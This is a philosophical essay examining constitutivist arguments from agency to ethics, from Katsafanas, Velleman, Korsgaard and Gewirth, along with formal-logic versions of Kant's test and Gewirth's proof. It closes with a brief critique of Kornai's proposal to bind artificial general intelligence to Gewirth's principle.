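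In *Normativity and the will to power*, Huddleston (2016) questions whether actions have the kind of constitutive aim Katsafanas supposes and asks, if they do, what it is and what would follow for normativity in general. A reviewer of *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Katsafanas's 2013 book developing the theory, complains that he is sometimes too quick to accept objections to rival accounts and to dismiss similar worries about his own.

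### Agents without drives

Katsafanas describes the premise about drives as "a fact about human motivation". An agent without drives might only want certain states of affairs to come about, such as a parcel reaching an address. It would take the shortest route and have nothing more to do once the parcel arrived. It would deal with obstacles because they were in the way, and would be better off without them. The argument from drives does not show that this agent aims to seek resistance. If it reflects on its motives, it may still aim at stable approval, but that aim has very little content.

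Katsafanas could deny that the parcel carrier is an agent, but he would then be putting drives into the definition of action, much as his imaginary opponent puts traffic laws into the definition of driving. Or he could accept that the reason to seek resistance applies only to beings with a psychology like ours, which would fit Leffler's suggestion that constitutivists settle for norms that bind most humans. Elsewhere Katsafanas reads Nietzsche as deriving the will to power from the bare idea of freedom, independently of any culture's values and institutions. But an argument from drives can show at most that a norm is independent of culture, not that it is independent of human psychology.

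Velleman's theory also relies on a drive. According to *Velleman's spandrel*, he thinks the will arose by accident from the combination of curiosity and self-awareness. A curious creature wants to understand what happens around it, and once it realises that its own behaviour is part of what happens, it wants to understand that too. A creature that was self-aware but not curious about itself would lack the aim of self-understanding. Velleman discusses planning software that adopts goals, tests strategies and revises its plans, but still seems to have "nobody home". On his view, behaviour that doesn't aim at intelligibility isn't action in the full sense. He can therefore say that all agents have the aim, but a capable planner might pursue its goals successfully without being an agent in this sense.

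### Bad actions and minimal effort

If the same feature makes something an action and sets the standard for good action, then every action seems to be good simply because it is an action. An ethical theory with this result would be strange, because nobody could act badly. Katsafanas calls this the bad action problem and attributes it to Peter Railton and Philip Clark.

Constitutivists reply that an agent can aim at something and fail to achieve it. A chess player has to aim at checkmate, but she can still lose. This reply isn't quite enough for Velleman, because the first step of his argument is that agents always know what they are intentionally doing, so every action already achieves some of what it aims at. He therefore adds that self-understanding comes in degrees, as Korsgaard says of an agent's unity. A woman who pours her coffee away on a whim may understand herself well enough to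 be acting, but she would have understood herself better if she had drunk it.

Katsafanas argues that this answer leads to another difficulty, the maximisation problem. Someone can want to know about quantum physics and be satisfied with a popular book, and an agent could likewise aim at self-understanding and be satisfied with a little of it. If acting commits her only to some self-understanding, it is unclear why she should prefer the action that makes the most sense to one that makes just enough. Velleman needs her to have that preference because he thinks the better reason is the one that gives her a better understanding of what she is doing. Katsafanas considers this a severe problem, and suspects that Velleman gets the stronger aim only by switching to a richer conception of action than the one he defended.

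Velleman could appeal here to what he told Clark, that a person deciding between options aims to do whichever makes more sense. Comparing the options would then be part of the aim. But the fact he began with doesn't support such a demanding aim, because someone who expects to take the less sensible of two intelligible options, and then takes it, knows what she is doing without observation just as well as anyone else.

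The problem also affects Katsafanas's theory. Stable approval sets a demanding standard, since it has to survive complete information about one's motives, but resistance comes in degrees. A drive that keeps someone looking for new objects might lead her to do an endless series of easy crosswords and never attempt a hard one. Requiring her to approve of the aim doesn't help, since she can approve of seeking challenges and be happy with small ones. Robertson argues similarly in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* that the theory can't adequately explain why we have more reason to do some things than others.

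Robertson also denies that constitutive aims can generate normativity. Katsafanas is willing to claim less than Korsgaard here. He allows that constitutive aims may be only one source of reasons among several, and that constitutivists may have to assume a separate norm that people should take the means to their ends. With that assumption, he can still say that everyone has some reason to seek resistance, though a tired person's reason to nap might easily outweigh it.

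## Korsgaard's route from a unified agent to the moral law

On Velleman's and Katsafanas's theories, every agent has some reason to make sense of herself or to seek resistance, but a murderer may have stronger opposing reasons. Christine Korsgaard wants to show more than this, that anyone who acts at all is already committed to the moral law, and so to valuing other people's humanity as well as her own. She starts by asking what makes a movement something a person does, rather than something that happens inside her.

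Korsgaard argues from the unity of the agent to Kant's Categorical Imperative. In an argument she published earlier, she goes from valuing anything at all to valuing humanity. To reach duties to other people, she also has to show that reasons are public, meaning that one person's reasons can bind another.

### What makes an act one's own

Slightly simplified from Katsafanas's reconstruction, the argument from unity runs:

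1. A self-conscious being can stand back from her desires and ask whether to act on them.
2. To choose among them, she needs a principle.
3. An act belongs to her, rather than to something at work in her, only if the principle she acts on unifies her.
4. Only the Categorical Imperative unifies her fully.
5. So the Categorical Imperative is the constitutive principle of action, and everyone who acts is committed to governing herself by it.

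Suppose a woman wants to go for a walk and also wants to keep working. Korsgaard thinks that another animal would be moved by its desires, whereas the woman can notice both of hers and ask whether either is a good reason to act. The first step of Korsgaard's argument requires only this ability, which adult humans plainly have, even if they often don't use it, as when they scratch an itch.

The second step, that the agent must choose on a principle, is less obvious, because she might just pick. Korsgaard replies that if the agent picked on no principle, nothing would distinguish her from whichever desire moved her. If she takes her wish for a walk as a reason, she has to treat the same wish as a reason in similar circumstances, unless she can point to a relevant difference. Even someone who follows every passing desire acts on the principle that the desire of the moment is a reason. This is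 a good argument that reasons are general, but it concerns one person's conduct on different occasions, so it doesn't yet involve anyone else.

The third step, in Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), borrows Plato's comparison of a person with a city. If some citizens raid a neighbouring town, their city hasn't gone to war, because the decision didn't pass through its institutions. Similarly, a person acts as a whole only when she deliberates and chooses in a way that makes her a unified system. Korsgaard thinks people make themselves into unified agents by acting on principles, rather than being unified beforehand.

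In *Constitutivism and the virtues*, Korsgaard (2019) later traces the categorical principle to an agent's autonomy and the instrumental principle to its efficacy. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution*, a review of her 2009 book, explains the idea by analysing action as making yourself the cause of some end. You have to take suitable means, or you won't cause the end. And you, rather than an impulse that happens to be in you, have to cause it. The reviewer finds this second requirement and the notion of unity behind it problematic.

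A smoker who has resolved to quit and then buys another packet is badly divided, but he is still the one who buys it, and we would be surprised if he blamed something inside him. Korsgaard can reply, as she does to the bad action problem, that unity comes in degrees. But then being an agent commits the smoker only to some unity, and this raises the maximisation problem again.

### Why this principle and not another

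The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Someone who always acts on her strongest desire will drop her plans whenever her desires change, so this principle unifies her only weakly. A principle of doing the honourable thing might unify her more. Korsgaard needs to show that every alternative to the Categorical Imperative fails to unify an agent fully.

Her case rests on an argument of Kant's about freedom. A free will has to act on some law, because acting for a reason means acting on a principle. But nothing outside the will can impose this law, or the will wouldn't be free. So the only condition on the law is that it be a law. The Categorical Imperative imposes exactly that condition, because it tells an agent to act only on a maxim that she could will as a law. (A maxim is a principle of the form "I will do this act for this purpose".)

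In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), however, Korsgaard distinguishes the Categorical Imperative from what she calls the moral law, which tells us to act only on maxims that all rational beings could agree to live by in a workable system of cooperation. She points out that the argument about freedom doesn't establish the moral law, because it doesn't settle what an agent's law has to cover. An agent whose law covers only the desire of the moment will behave as though she had no self-control. If it covers the interests of her whole life, she will be some sort of egoist. She arrives at morality only if it covers every rational being.

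An egoist who ranks her interests, keeps her resolutions and never regrets a choice is a serious problem for the argument from unity. She seems at least as unified as a saint, who has to balance the claims of many people and may feel torn. She is fully unified if full unity means only that her principles fit together and govern what she does.

In *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), Allan Gibbard makes this complaint about Korsgaard's project in general, objecting that a consistent life need not be a moral one. His example, which Street later adopted, is a coherent Caligula who can pursue other people's suffering for a lifetime without contradicting himself. Street accepts this, but Korsgaard has to find something wrong with Caligula as an agent.

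Korsgaard could answer that Caligula resembles Plato's tyrant, whose life is orderly only because a single passion controls it, and so Caligula does not govern himself. That describes an addict well enough. But Caligula might step back from his love of suffering, ask whether it gives him a reason, and decide that it does. Korsgaard then has to show that he stopped reflecting too early, and for that she relies on her older argument.

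### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

The older argument turns on what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which you value yourself and find your life worth living. Camille's reasons come from being an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and her obligations come from what these identities forbid. People appeal to this connection when they say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that". The argument continues:

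1. Camille is reflective, so she can't act without taking something to be a reason.
2. Her reasons come from her practical identities.
3. She could give up any particular identity, by emigrating or leaving Auguste, but if she gave them all up she would have no reasons left.
4. Her need for some identity or other doesn't come from being French or an artist. It comes from being human, that is, from being a reflective animal who needs reasons.
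5. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must also treat her humanity as one.

Korsgaard concludes that Camille can't act at all without valuing her own humanity, since valuing it is a condition of valuing anything else.

The second step may tie obligation too closely to identity. G. A. Cohen, who commented on Korsgaard's lectures, said that he could give nothing to distant people who were dying, think this wrong, and remain himself in every sense that mattered. In a passage that Downing quotes on a blog, Cohen adds that he might lose his grip on himself if he suddenly became very generous. Korsgaard could reply that an obligation depends on how Cohen values himself rather than on what he is usually like. Even so, it is an exaggeration to say that he would lose his identity whenever he ignored an obligation he recognises.

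There is also a gap between the fourth and fifth steps. A diabetic needs insulin because she is diabetic, and she values the insulin, but she doesn't have to value being diabetic. Likewise, Camille might need a practical identity because she is human, yet not value her humanity. Korsgaard would reply that the diabetic values something further, her life, which explains why the insulin matters. If Camille keeps asking why her needs matter, she too must come to something she values for its own sake. That may be so, but it isn't clear why it has to be her own humanity rather than, say, Auguste or painting.

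Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, reports a similar objection from Andrea Sangiovanni, who argues that our reasons for thinking something good are distinct from our theory of what valuing consists in. Even if paintings are valuable only because people value them, Camille's reason to finish one may be that it is beautiful, and need not involve her own power to confer value. Paul Guyer raises a different difficulty. If the conclusion is that Camille must value her humanity in order to be an agent, we can ask why she should care about being an agent. David Enoch asks a similar question about constitutivism in general. Guyer thinks Kant treated freedom as valuable from the start, without deriving its value from anyone's commitments.

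Even if the argument works, it doesn't tell Camille which identities to have. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, makes this point as part of a dilemma about giving laws to oneself. Choosing a law without a prior standard is arbitrary, but if there is a prior standard, that standard has the authority and the lawgiving is redundant. Korsgaard's standard is that Camille must value humanity, which might rule out some identities and require others. But most ordinary questions concern identities that it permits, such as how much of her life to give to painting and how much to Auguste. On these questions, O'Shea argues, Korsgaard leaves her with little more than consistency and whatever she happens to endorse.

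### The Mafioso

Cohen's best-known objection concerns an identity that seems to require wrongdoing. He imagines a Mafioso who rejects the golden rule and lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code calls for something hideous and the Mafioso recoils from it, he does it anyway because he thinks he has to. He is reflective, values himself under a description, and would lose his self-respect if he backed out, so on Korsgaard's account he seems to have an obligation to commit the crime.

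Korsgaard partly accepts this. She says the Mafioso is, in a real sense, bound by the law he has made for himself until he makes another. But she thinks reflection has its own rule, which is to continue until no further question arises. If he asked why it matters that he be strong and honourable, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. He would then have to value other people's humanity too, which would commit him to giving up his role.

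The concession is uncomfortable because it means that, until he reflects further, the Mafioso really does have an obligation to do something hideous, which most people would deny. It also isn't clear that further reflection would cancel the obligation. Korsgaard says in *The Sources of Normativity* that laws arising from a more fundamental identity don't abolish the others and don't always override them. So he might still have an obligation to kill his victim after reflection, alongside an obligation to spare him.

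Korsgaard could reply that this conflict is unlike the ordinary one between being a good friend and a good colleague. Someone who values humanity can hold both of those roles, but he can't consistently hold a role that treats other people's lives as worthless. This seems right if "humanity" means everyone's humanity, but the argument so far has shown, at best, only that the Mafioso must value his own.

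### Are reasons public?

Korsgaard denies that consistency alone can close this gap. If the Mafioso's humanity makes his desires into reasons, consistency forces him to admit that his victim's humanity does the same for the victim's desires. But those are reasons for the victim, and the Mafioso can admit that they exist and still have no reason to spare the victim. The two could have separate sets of reasons and be permanently at odds. Korsgaard adds that even if the argument from consistency worked, it would only give the Mafioso a duty to himself to treat the victim well, not a duty to the victim.

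She argues instead that reasons were never private. She models this on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to communicate. Suppose I use "S" for a sensation that only I can identify, and apply it whenever I like. Then I can never apply it wrongly, and a word that I can't misuse has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks that meaning therefore requires two parties, one who lays down how to use the word and one who can obey or fail to obey. A reason has the same structure. In a reflective person, the thinking part lays down the law and the acting part can disobey it. But if I can bind myself in this way, someone else must be able to bind me too.

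Her examples are meant to show how easily this happens. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring her, and you would normally offer an excuse. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you realise that you would resent it and would think the other person ought to stop. In thinking this, you see yourself as one person among others, so you must accept that you ought to stop too. Korsgaard claims that the argument never really fails, because to escape it you would have to hear the stranger's words as mere noise.

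That claim is hard to believe. Caligula understands every word his victims say, and he enjoys their pleas. He can also agree that he would resent the same treatment. But he doesn't accept that the victims' objections count for him as his own would. Korsgaard needs language to supply this last step, but a person can understand someone without taking her side.

Wittgenstein's argument supports the claim that other people must be able to understand and criticise our reasons. Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that our reasons are also reasons for them. In chess, for example, your opponent can understand why you have reason to capture her queen, and she could tell you if you were wrong about it. Your reason is as public as the meaning of a word, but it gives her no reason to let you have the queen.

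Korsgaard also considers a student who asks to see her teacher. The teacher is busy and suggests three o'clock tomorrow, and the student agrees. Korsgaard thinks it is natural to say that they have reasoned together to a shared decision. If reasons were private, each would have to withdraw, consult her own reasons and announce a result, until the announcements happened to match. The first description seems truer to how people talk, but two egoists could also settle on three o'clock, so the conversation doesn't prove that the reasons are shared. Korsgaard also qualifies the example of calling someone's name. Strictly speaking, she says, other people's needs and demands are candidates for being reasons, just as our own desires are. An egoist could therefore consider the demand and turn it down.

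Korsgaard's case is stronger against an egoist who relies on other people's cooperation while refusing to count their reasons. Someone who expects a passer-by to give her directions just because she asked seems to claim an authority she would deny him. Such inconsistencies are common, and pointing them out can change people's minds. But a careful egoist can avoid them by treating her request only as a means of getting directions, without supposing that anyone owes her an answer. Jack Samuel tries to block this reply by arguing that agency itself depends on relations with other people.

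### Testing a false promise

Even if everyone is committed to the moral law, we still have to find out what it requires. Kant's test is whether you could will your maxim as a universal law. Korsgaard emphasises that the test concerns how an act and a purpose fit together. She adapts three maxims from Plato: keeping my own weapon because I want it, refusing to return yours because I want it, and refusing to return yours because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. Only the second is bad, even though it has the same purpose as the first and the same act as the third.

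Kant's most famous example is a false promise. Karli wants money to travel, so she considers borrowing it from Jan and promising to repay her, with no intention of doing so. The test goes as follows:

1. State the maxim: "I will make a false promise to repay in order to get money."
2. Imagine a world in which everyone who wants money does the same.
3. Ask whether Karli could act on her maxim in that world without contradiction.

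Philosophers disagree about what the contradiction is. On the logical reading, promising couldn't exist in such a world, so Karli can't conceive of making a false promise there. This reading doesn't easily explain why murder is wrong, because murder doesn't depend on any convention and remains possible however many people commit it. On the teleological reading, the universal law conflicts with purposes that rational beings naturally have, such as happiness. Korsgaard prefers a practical reading, on which the maxim would defeat its own purpose. If everyone who needed money lied, nobody would lend money because of a promise, so Karli wouldn't get the loan.

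G. W. F. Hegel objected that the test is empty, because a world without promises or property involves no contradiction. A contradiction appears only if we already assume that these practices should exist, and then the moral content comes from that assumption rather than from the test. The practical reading gives Korsgaard a good answer to the first part of this objection. Karli herself supplies the missing content, because she wants to get money by making a promise and so needs other people to keep the practice going while she abuses it. The test detects this conflict without assuming that promising is good.

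The answer works less well when the wrongdoer doesn't depend on other people's restraint. A man who kills for revenge and doesn't care what happens to him afterwards could achieve his purpose even if everyone did the same. The test also seems to condemn some innocent people. A commuter who takes the six o'clock train to avoid the crowds would fail to avoid them if everyone joined her. She passes the test if we restate her maxim as "I will travel when the trains are quiet", which everyone could adopt. But if we choose that wording because we already know she has done nothing wrong, Hegel's complaint applies again.

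Korsgaard agrees that her argument for the Categorical Imperative leaves its content open until we say whom the law must cover, but she denies that the moral law is empty. This gap may have mattered less to Kant himself. According to Schafer's *Kant* (2019), Kant held that we become aware of the nature of practical reason through our consciousness of the moral law, so he wasn't trying to persuade a sceptic to accept morality from a neutral starting point. A constitutivist who does want to persuade the sceptic this way can't use moral knowledge to choose the maxims.

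### A formal version of the test

Formal logic is a good way to find out how much content the universal-law test needs, because every assumption must be stated. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) presents Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), which is intended for artificial moral agents, AI systems that can reason about what they ought to do. Many earlier systems relied on moral rules that their designers wrote in, such as "do not harm". Olson wants a system that can work out such rules from the universal-law test and ordinary non-moral facts.

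FULL follows the practical reading. A maxim M has the form For(act, purpose), and the system turns it into a universal law, UL(M), by replacing names such as "Karli" and "Jan" with variables. M is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from the background facts together with the agent's willing both M and UL(M). Olson also supplies rules about willing:

- An agent who wills something does not will its opposite.
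- An agent who wills something wills everything that follows from it.
- Acting on a maxim implies that the act causes the purpose.
- Willing anything requires being alive.

Olson proved from these rules and some background facts that three maxims are impermissible: making a false promise to get travel money, murdering a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely, and never helping anyone in order to have leisure. In FULL, the contradictions about promising and murder concern the agent's own purpose and yield strict prohibitions. The contradiction about helping concerns being alive, which willing itself requires, and yields only a duty to help somebody at some time.

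None of the background facts is a moral rule, so this is a real answer to the charge that the test can't produce any verdicts. But the facts are doing a great deal. For the false promise, Olson assumes that:

- somebody other than Karli wants travel money;
- a promise to repay gets someone money only if the other party believes it;
- people believe such promises only if nobody in their world makes false ones.

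The last assumption is false, since people often believe false promises. It also makes the universal law unnecessary. Karli's maxim succeeds only if Jan believes her, and Jan believes her only if nobody makes false promises. But Karli is making one, so her maxim contradicts the background facts even before we imagine anyone else adopting it.

Olson acknowledges that practices such as promising survive occasional breaches, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". A more realistic assumption would be that people stop believing promises when most of them are false. The universal law would then contribute to the argument, but a large share of those making promises would have to want travel money, rather than just one other person.

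The proof about murder does use the universal law. It assumes that somebody else wants to be hired over Karli, and that murdering rivals gets her a secure job only if nobody murders her. If everyone in her position killed their rivals, somebody would kill Karli. The proof depends on her wanting to keep the job, so it wouldn't apply to the man who kills for revenge and doesn't care about surviving.

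For the maxim of never helping, Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that no rational agent can stay alive without someone else's help. The second assumption is reasonable for human beings, who need care as infants and doctors when they are ill, but the proof wouldn't apply to an artificial agent that could maintain itself. The resulting duty is also odd because, strictly, it requires Karli to help someone for the purpose of having leisure, which is not the motive Kant had in mind.

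Someone also has to write the maxims. Olson leaves the circumstances of an act out of them to keep people from tailoring a maxim until it passes, but this doesn't settle how to describe the act itself. If Karli's maxim for killing Jan said only that she "destroys a collection of cells", FULL might permit it. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment, so the system may reduce the need for human moral intuition without removing it.

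## Gewirth's route from acting for a purpose to human rights

Korsgaard's argument for duties to others relies on a thick conception of agency and on the doubtful claim that reasons are public. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought a thinner conception was enough. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argues that anyone who acts voluntarily for a purpose and reasons consistently must grant every agent rights to freedom and well-being.

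### The argument in the agent's own voice

Gewirth has the agent speak for herself, because each line is supposed to be a judgment that she can't avoid. Slightly simplified from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, she reasons as follows:

1. I am acting voluntarily for some purpose E.
2. E is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve E or any other purpose.
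4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods, and I must have them.
5. So other people ought not to interfere with them. In other words, I have a right to them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent has the same right.

"Good" in the second line means only "worth achieving" by whatever standards she has. In this sense, a burglar thinks it would be good to get into the house, and Caligula thinks it would be good to hear his victims scream.

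The third line supplies most of the content. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through one's own informed and unforced choice. Coercion, deception and addiction can take it away. Well-being has three levels. Basic well-being includes life, health and mental equilibrium, along with the food and shelter that sustain them. Nonsubtractive well-being is whatever keeps an agent's abilities from shrinking, such as not being robbed or slandered. Additive well-being is whatever expands them, such as education, self-esteem and income.

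A mountaineer and a tomato grower need different equipment, but both need to be alive and reasonably healthy. It is less clear that everyone needs goods at the third level, such as wealth. A monk whose purpose is to own nothing would fail if he became rich. In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld defines a generic condition of agency as one whose absence damages an agent's ability to act, or to act successfully, whatever her purposes. Life meets this definition but wealth may not, so a sound argument might support fewer rights than Gewirth's does.

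Gewirth calls his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires every agent to respect her own rights to freedom and well-being and those of the people her actions affect. She must not interfere with their freedom or well-being, and she must help people who can't secure these by their own efforts, if she can do so without a comparable loss to herself. Gewirth went on to argue that the principle justifies a democratic state and even rights to economic democracy.

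Gewirth calls his approach the dialectically necessary method. He claims only that the burglar must think his purpose is good, and then asks what else the burglar must think to avoid contradicting himself. Gewirth hopes to avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is" by starting from the agent's own evaluation rather than from a fact about what agents need. If the argument works, it proves that every rational agent must hold that agents have rights, which is strictly weaker than proving that they have them. Gewirth thinks this is enough in practice, because a rational agent can't do better than follow what she logically must accept.

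Deryck Beyleveld, a legal philosopher who has defended the argument for decades, has since revised this account of the method. On his view, an agent who rejects the principle misunderstands what it is to be an agent. Her mistake isn't purely logical, and she doesn't stop being an agent by making it. This avoids the bad action problem, since people can act while misunderstanding themselves. It also means that the principle's authority comes from self-understanding. Beyleveld thinks that nobody can coherently ask why she should care about understanding herself, because she would be ascribing purposes to herself while implying that she isn't an agent.

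### From a need to a right

Most critics accept something like the fourth line and reject the fifth. Alasdair MacIntyre objects in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is different from having a right to it. If I have a right to something, others ought not to stop me from having it, but this doesn't follow if I only need it. MacIntyre adds that rights depend on socially established rules, which many societies have lacked. He compares claiming a right in such a society to presenting a cheque where money doesn't exist.

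Gewirth has a fair reply to the point about history. The agent doesn't need the legal vocabulary of rights, as long as she thinks that others ought to leave her alone. But MacIntyre's first objection is that she doesn't have to think this either.

Gewirth argues that she must. If she denied having the right, she would be saying that it is acceptable for others to leave her without freedom and well-being. She can't find this acceptable, because she must have them. But "acceptable" can mean two things. A chess player finds the loss of her queen unacceptable in that she will do all she can to prevent it, but she doesn't think her opponent is doing anything wrong by attacking it. Caligula could likewise fight off his assassins without thinking that they ought to stop.

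Bernard Williams makes a related objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. He agrees that an agent needs freedom and has reason to resist anyone who threatens it, but he denies that she has to lay down a rule about how others should treat her. She would have to consider what others could accept if she were making rules for everybody, but wanting to achieve her purposes doesn't put her in that position.

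Beyleveld's defence begins by applying the instrumental principle to an agent called Agnes. Some conditions are necessary for all her ends, so she must accept that she ought to defend them from interference against her will. Because this applies only to interference against her will, she may release other people from their duties to her. A monk can therefore keep his right to property and still give everything away.

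Beyleveld then gives three arguments that Agnes must also claim a right:

- Agnes can't do what she ought to do if Brian takes away the conditions she needs. So, to be consistent, she must hold that he ought not to.
- Agnes must be opposed to Brian's interference, and no other judgment about interference that she accepts requires this attitude.
- Suppose Agnes were impartial and let Brian's "ought" govern her conduct as her own does. She would then have to protect his agency. Beyleveld thinks that this could happen only if her original "ought" already implied a right.

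None of these arguments seems to be enough. A goalkeeper ought to save the shot, and he can't if the striker shoots well, but it doesn't follow that the striker ought to miss. In the second argument, Agnes's belief that interference would wreck her plans already gives her a good reason to oppose it. In the third, the duty could come from the impartiality. Without it, Agnes's "ought" applies only to her own actions, not to Brian's.

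### From my right to everyone's

Suppose that Agnes does claim a right. Gewirth's case for extending it to others is what Beyleveld calls the argument from the sufficiency of agency, and he complains that most commentators overlook it. It runs:

1. Agnes must hold that she has the right, whatever else is true of her, because she is an agent.
2. Suppose she says that she has it only because of some further property D, which agents as such needn't have.
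3. Then she must admit that she would have no right if she lacked D.
4. This contradicts the first line.
5. So she must regard being an agent as sufficient for having the right, and Brian is an agent too.

This works very well against someone who says that she has rights because she is clever, or rich, or an emperor. She would still have to claim her freedom if she lost any of these properties. It works less well if D is the property of being Agnes. Only Agnes has that property, and she can't lack it, so she can admit that she would have no right without it and still claim the right.

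Beyleveld discusses a version of this objection that he attributes to J. Scheuermann. Agnes is an agent, but she is also the particular agent who necessarily values Agnes's purposes, and she might base her claim on being that particular agent. Beyleveld replies that she can't be that agent without the general capacities that make anyone an agent, such as believing, valuing and reasoning, so she must regard these as the ground of her right. But the capacities could be necessary for being that agent without being the ground of her right, just as a winning lottery ticket has to be a ticket, though being a ticket isn't what entitles its holder to the prize.

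Williams's objection, as Beyleveld reports it, is that Agnes's claim rests on her need for the conditions of agency, and she needs only her own freedom, not Brian's. Beyleveld answers that this confuses two arguments. He infers Brian's right from the fact that Agnes must claim a right to her freedom, not from her need for it, and he thinks that whatever justifies her claim has to apply to every agent. Agnes's needs determine only the content of the right.

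The answer has some force, but it depends heavily on the fifth line of Gewirth's argument. If Agnes really claims a right, as something that Brian has reason to respect, she owes him a ground he could recognise, and "because I'm me" does not seem to be one. If she is merely insisting on what she needs, consistency requires her only to accept that Brian will insist on what he needs. Gewirth therefore requires a claim modest enough to follow from need but strong enough to extend to everyone. He calls it a "prudential" right. Beyleveld admits that Gewirth uses the word in two senses, and blames this for the most persistent misunderstanding of the argument.

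Beyleveld also has a fallback argument for people who already accept some equality. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. Nobody can sincerely grant someone a right while denying her the means she needs to exercise it, and exercising any right requires freedom and well-being. So anyone who accepts Article 1 should accept the Principle of Generic Consistency. This argument is much safer, and it could matter in human rights law, but it gives Caligula no reason to change because he doesn't accept that people are equal.

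### What a computer proved

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, checked the argument with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that verifies every step of a formal proof). They combined two logics. One, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, deals with conditional obligations of the form "φ ought to be the case, given σ". It was designed for situations in which someone has broken one duty and thereby acquired another. For example, someone who has broken a promise ought to apologise.

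The other logic, by David Kaplan, deals with words such as "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking and when. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, though nobody has to be where she is. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use this idea to represent Gewirth's method, treating a claim as dialectically necessary if it is true from every speaker's perspective.

Three of their premises come more or less directly from Gewirth. Whatever an agent acts for is good for her, whatever she needs for something good is also good for her, and she needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. They also stipulate that anyone might have or lack freedom and well-being. To make the argument valid, they had to add the following:

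- **Essential agency:** anyone who is an agent from one perspective is an agent from every perspective.
- **Seeking the good:** any possible state of affairs ought to obtain, given that it is good for someone a priori, meaning from every perspective.
- **Ought implies ought to can:** if something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible.
- **Interference:** somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it isn't actually possible for it to obtain.

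The 2018 theorem is that every agent, from her own perspective, has a right to her freedom and well-being. An egoist could accept this, since it lets each agent claim a right for herself. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, extended the proof to the conclusion Gewirth wanted, that from any agent's perspective every agent has the right. A laptop can verify the extended proof in under a second. They also showed that the premises are consistent, using a program that found a model with two possible worlds and one individual. The 2026 version of *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* contains both theorems.

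So the conclusion follows from the premises, and anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise, most obviously the one about seeking the good. "Ought" is impersonal in Carmo and Jones's logic, where a formula states that something ought to be the case without specifying whose "ought" it is. The premise therefore lets Agnes infer that something simply ought to be from the fact that it is good for her, which is the step MacIntyre and Williams reject. Once she has taken that step, extending the right to Brian is easy, and the proofs of the weaker and stronger theorems are almost the same.

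The premise is also much stronger than it looks. In this logic, φ can be obligatory given σ only if both hold together in some possible world. The premise makes every possible state of affairs obligatory given that it is good a priori for an individual, so each one must be good a priori for that individual in some world. But what holds a priori doesn't vary between worlds. Every possible state of affairs is therefore good a priori for everyone, and every contingent state of affairs ought to be the case.

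One such state of affairs is Agnes's lacking freedom and well-being. The axioms therefore imply both that she ought to have them and that she ought to lack them. The consistency check didn't detect this because the logic allows conflicting obligations. For the same reason, the proof doesn't depend on Agnes's actions. In the proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, no later step relies on the lines stating that she acts for a purpose and that her purpose is good. The axioms give every individual the same right, whether or not it is an agent.

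Fuenmayor and Benzmüller could probably repair this by replacing the conditional obligation with an ordinary conditional: if something that might or might not obtain is good for someone a priori, it ought to obtain. Agnes's purposes would then matter, because from every perspective she is an agent and so needs freedom and well-being. But the repaired premise would make the disputed move from need to obligation even more explicit.

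The premise about interference is doubtful too. It implies that whenever someone can't be healthy, somebody is interfering with her health, which is false of many diseases. The proof relies on this direction of the premise, because it treats "it ought to be possible for Agnes to have well-being" as equivalent to "nobody ought to interfere with her well-being".

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wanted to show that a computer can represent a complicated ethical theory without trivialising it, and they say they don't aim to defend Gewirth. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) uses their work as a case study for a general framework of this kind. For readers who want to know whether Gewirth is right, the main benefit of their work is that it makes the assumptions explicit enough to test.

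### Kornai's proposal for artificial general intelligence

The call for a formal proof came from a worry about AI safety. *Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems with at least human levels of autonomy and rationality. Kornai estimates that safety from an existential threat would require no more than one error in 10<sup>64</sup> logical operations. He argues that no physical safeguard could be that reliable, since physicists know even the best-measured constants to only about twelve digits. He therefore looks for a guarantee in mathematics.

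Kornai hopes to bind AGIs to the Principle of Generic Consistency in the way that mathematics binds a machine trying to square the circle with ruler and compass. We know in advance that the machine will fail, whatever its other goals and however clever it is. This guarantee would be minimal, since an AGI would have to respect people's freedom and well-being but wouldn't have to work for humanity's benefit or preserve the detail of human values. Kornai thinks that if Gewirth's argument is free of error, it will "trump" the orthogonality thesis for systems that can follow it.

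The comparison with geometry is misleading, though, because nobody can square the circle, even by being irrational, whereas an agent can violate somebody's rights. Gewirth's theorem would show only that she can't do so consistently. Kornai concedes that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that people live in contradiction all the time. He also cites Robert Nozick's point that a philosopher can offer only rational reasons to be rational.

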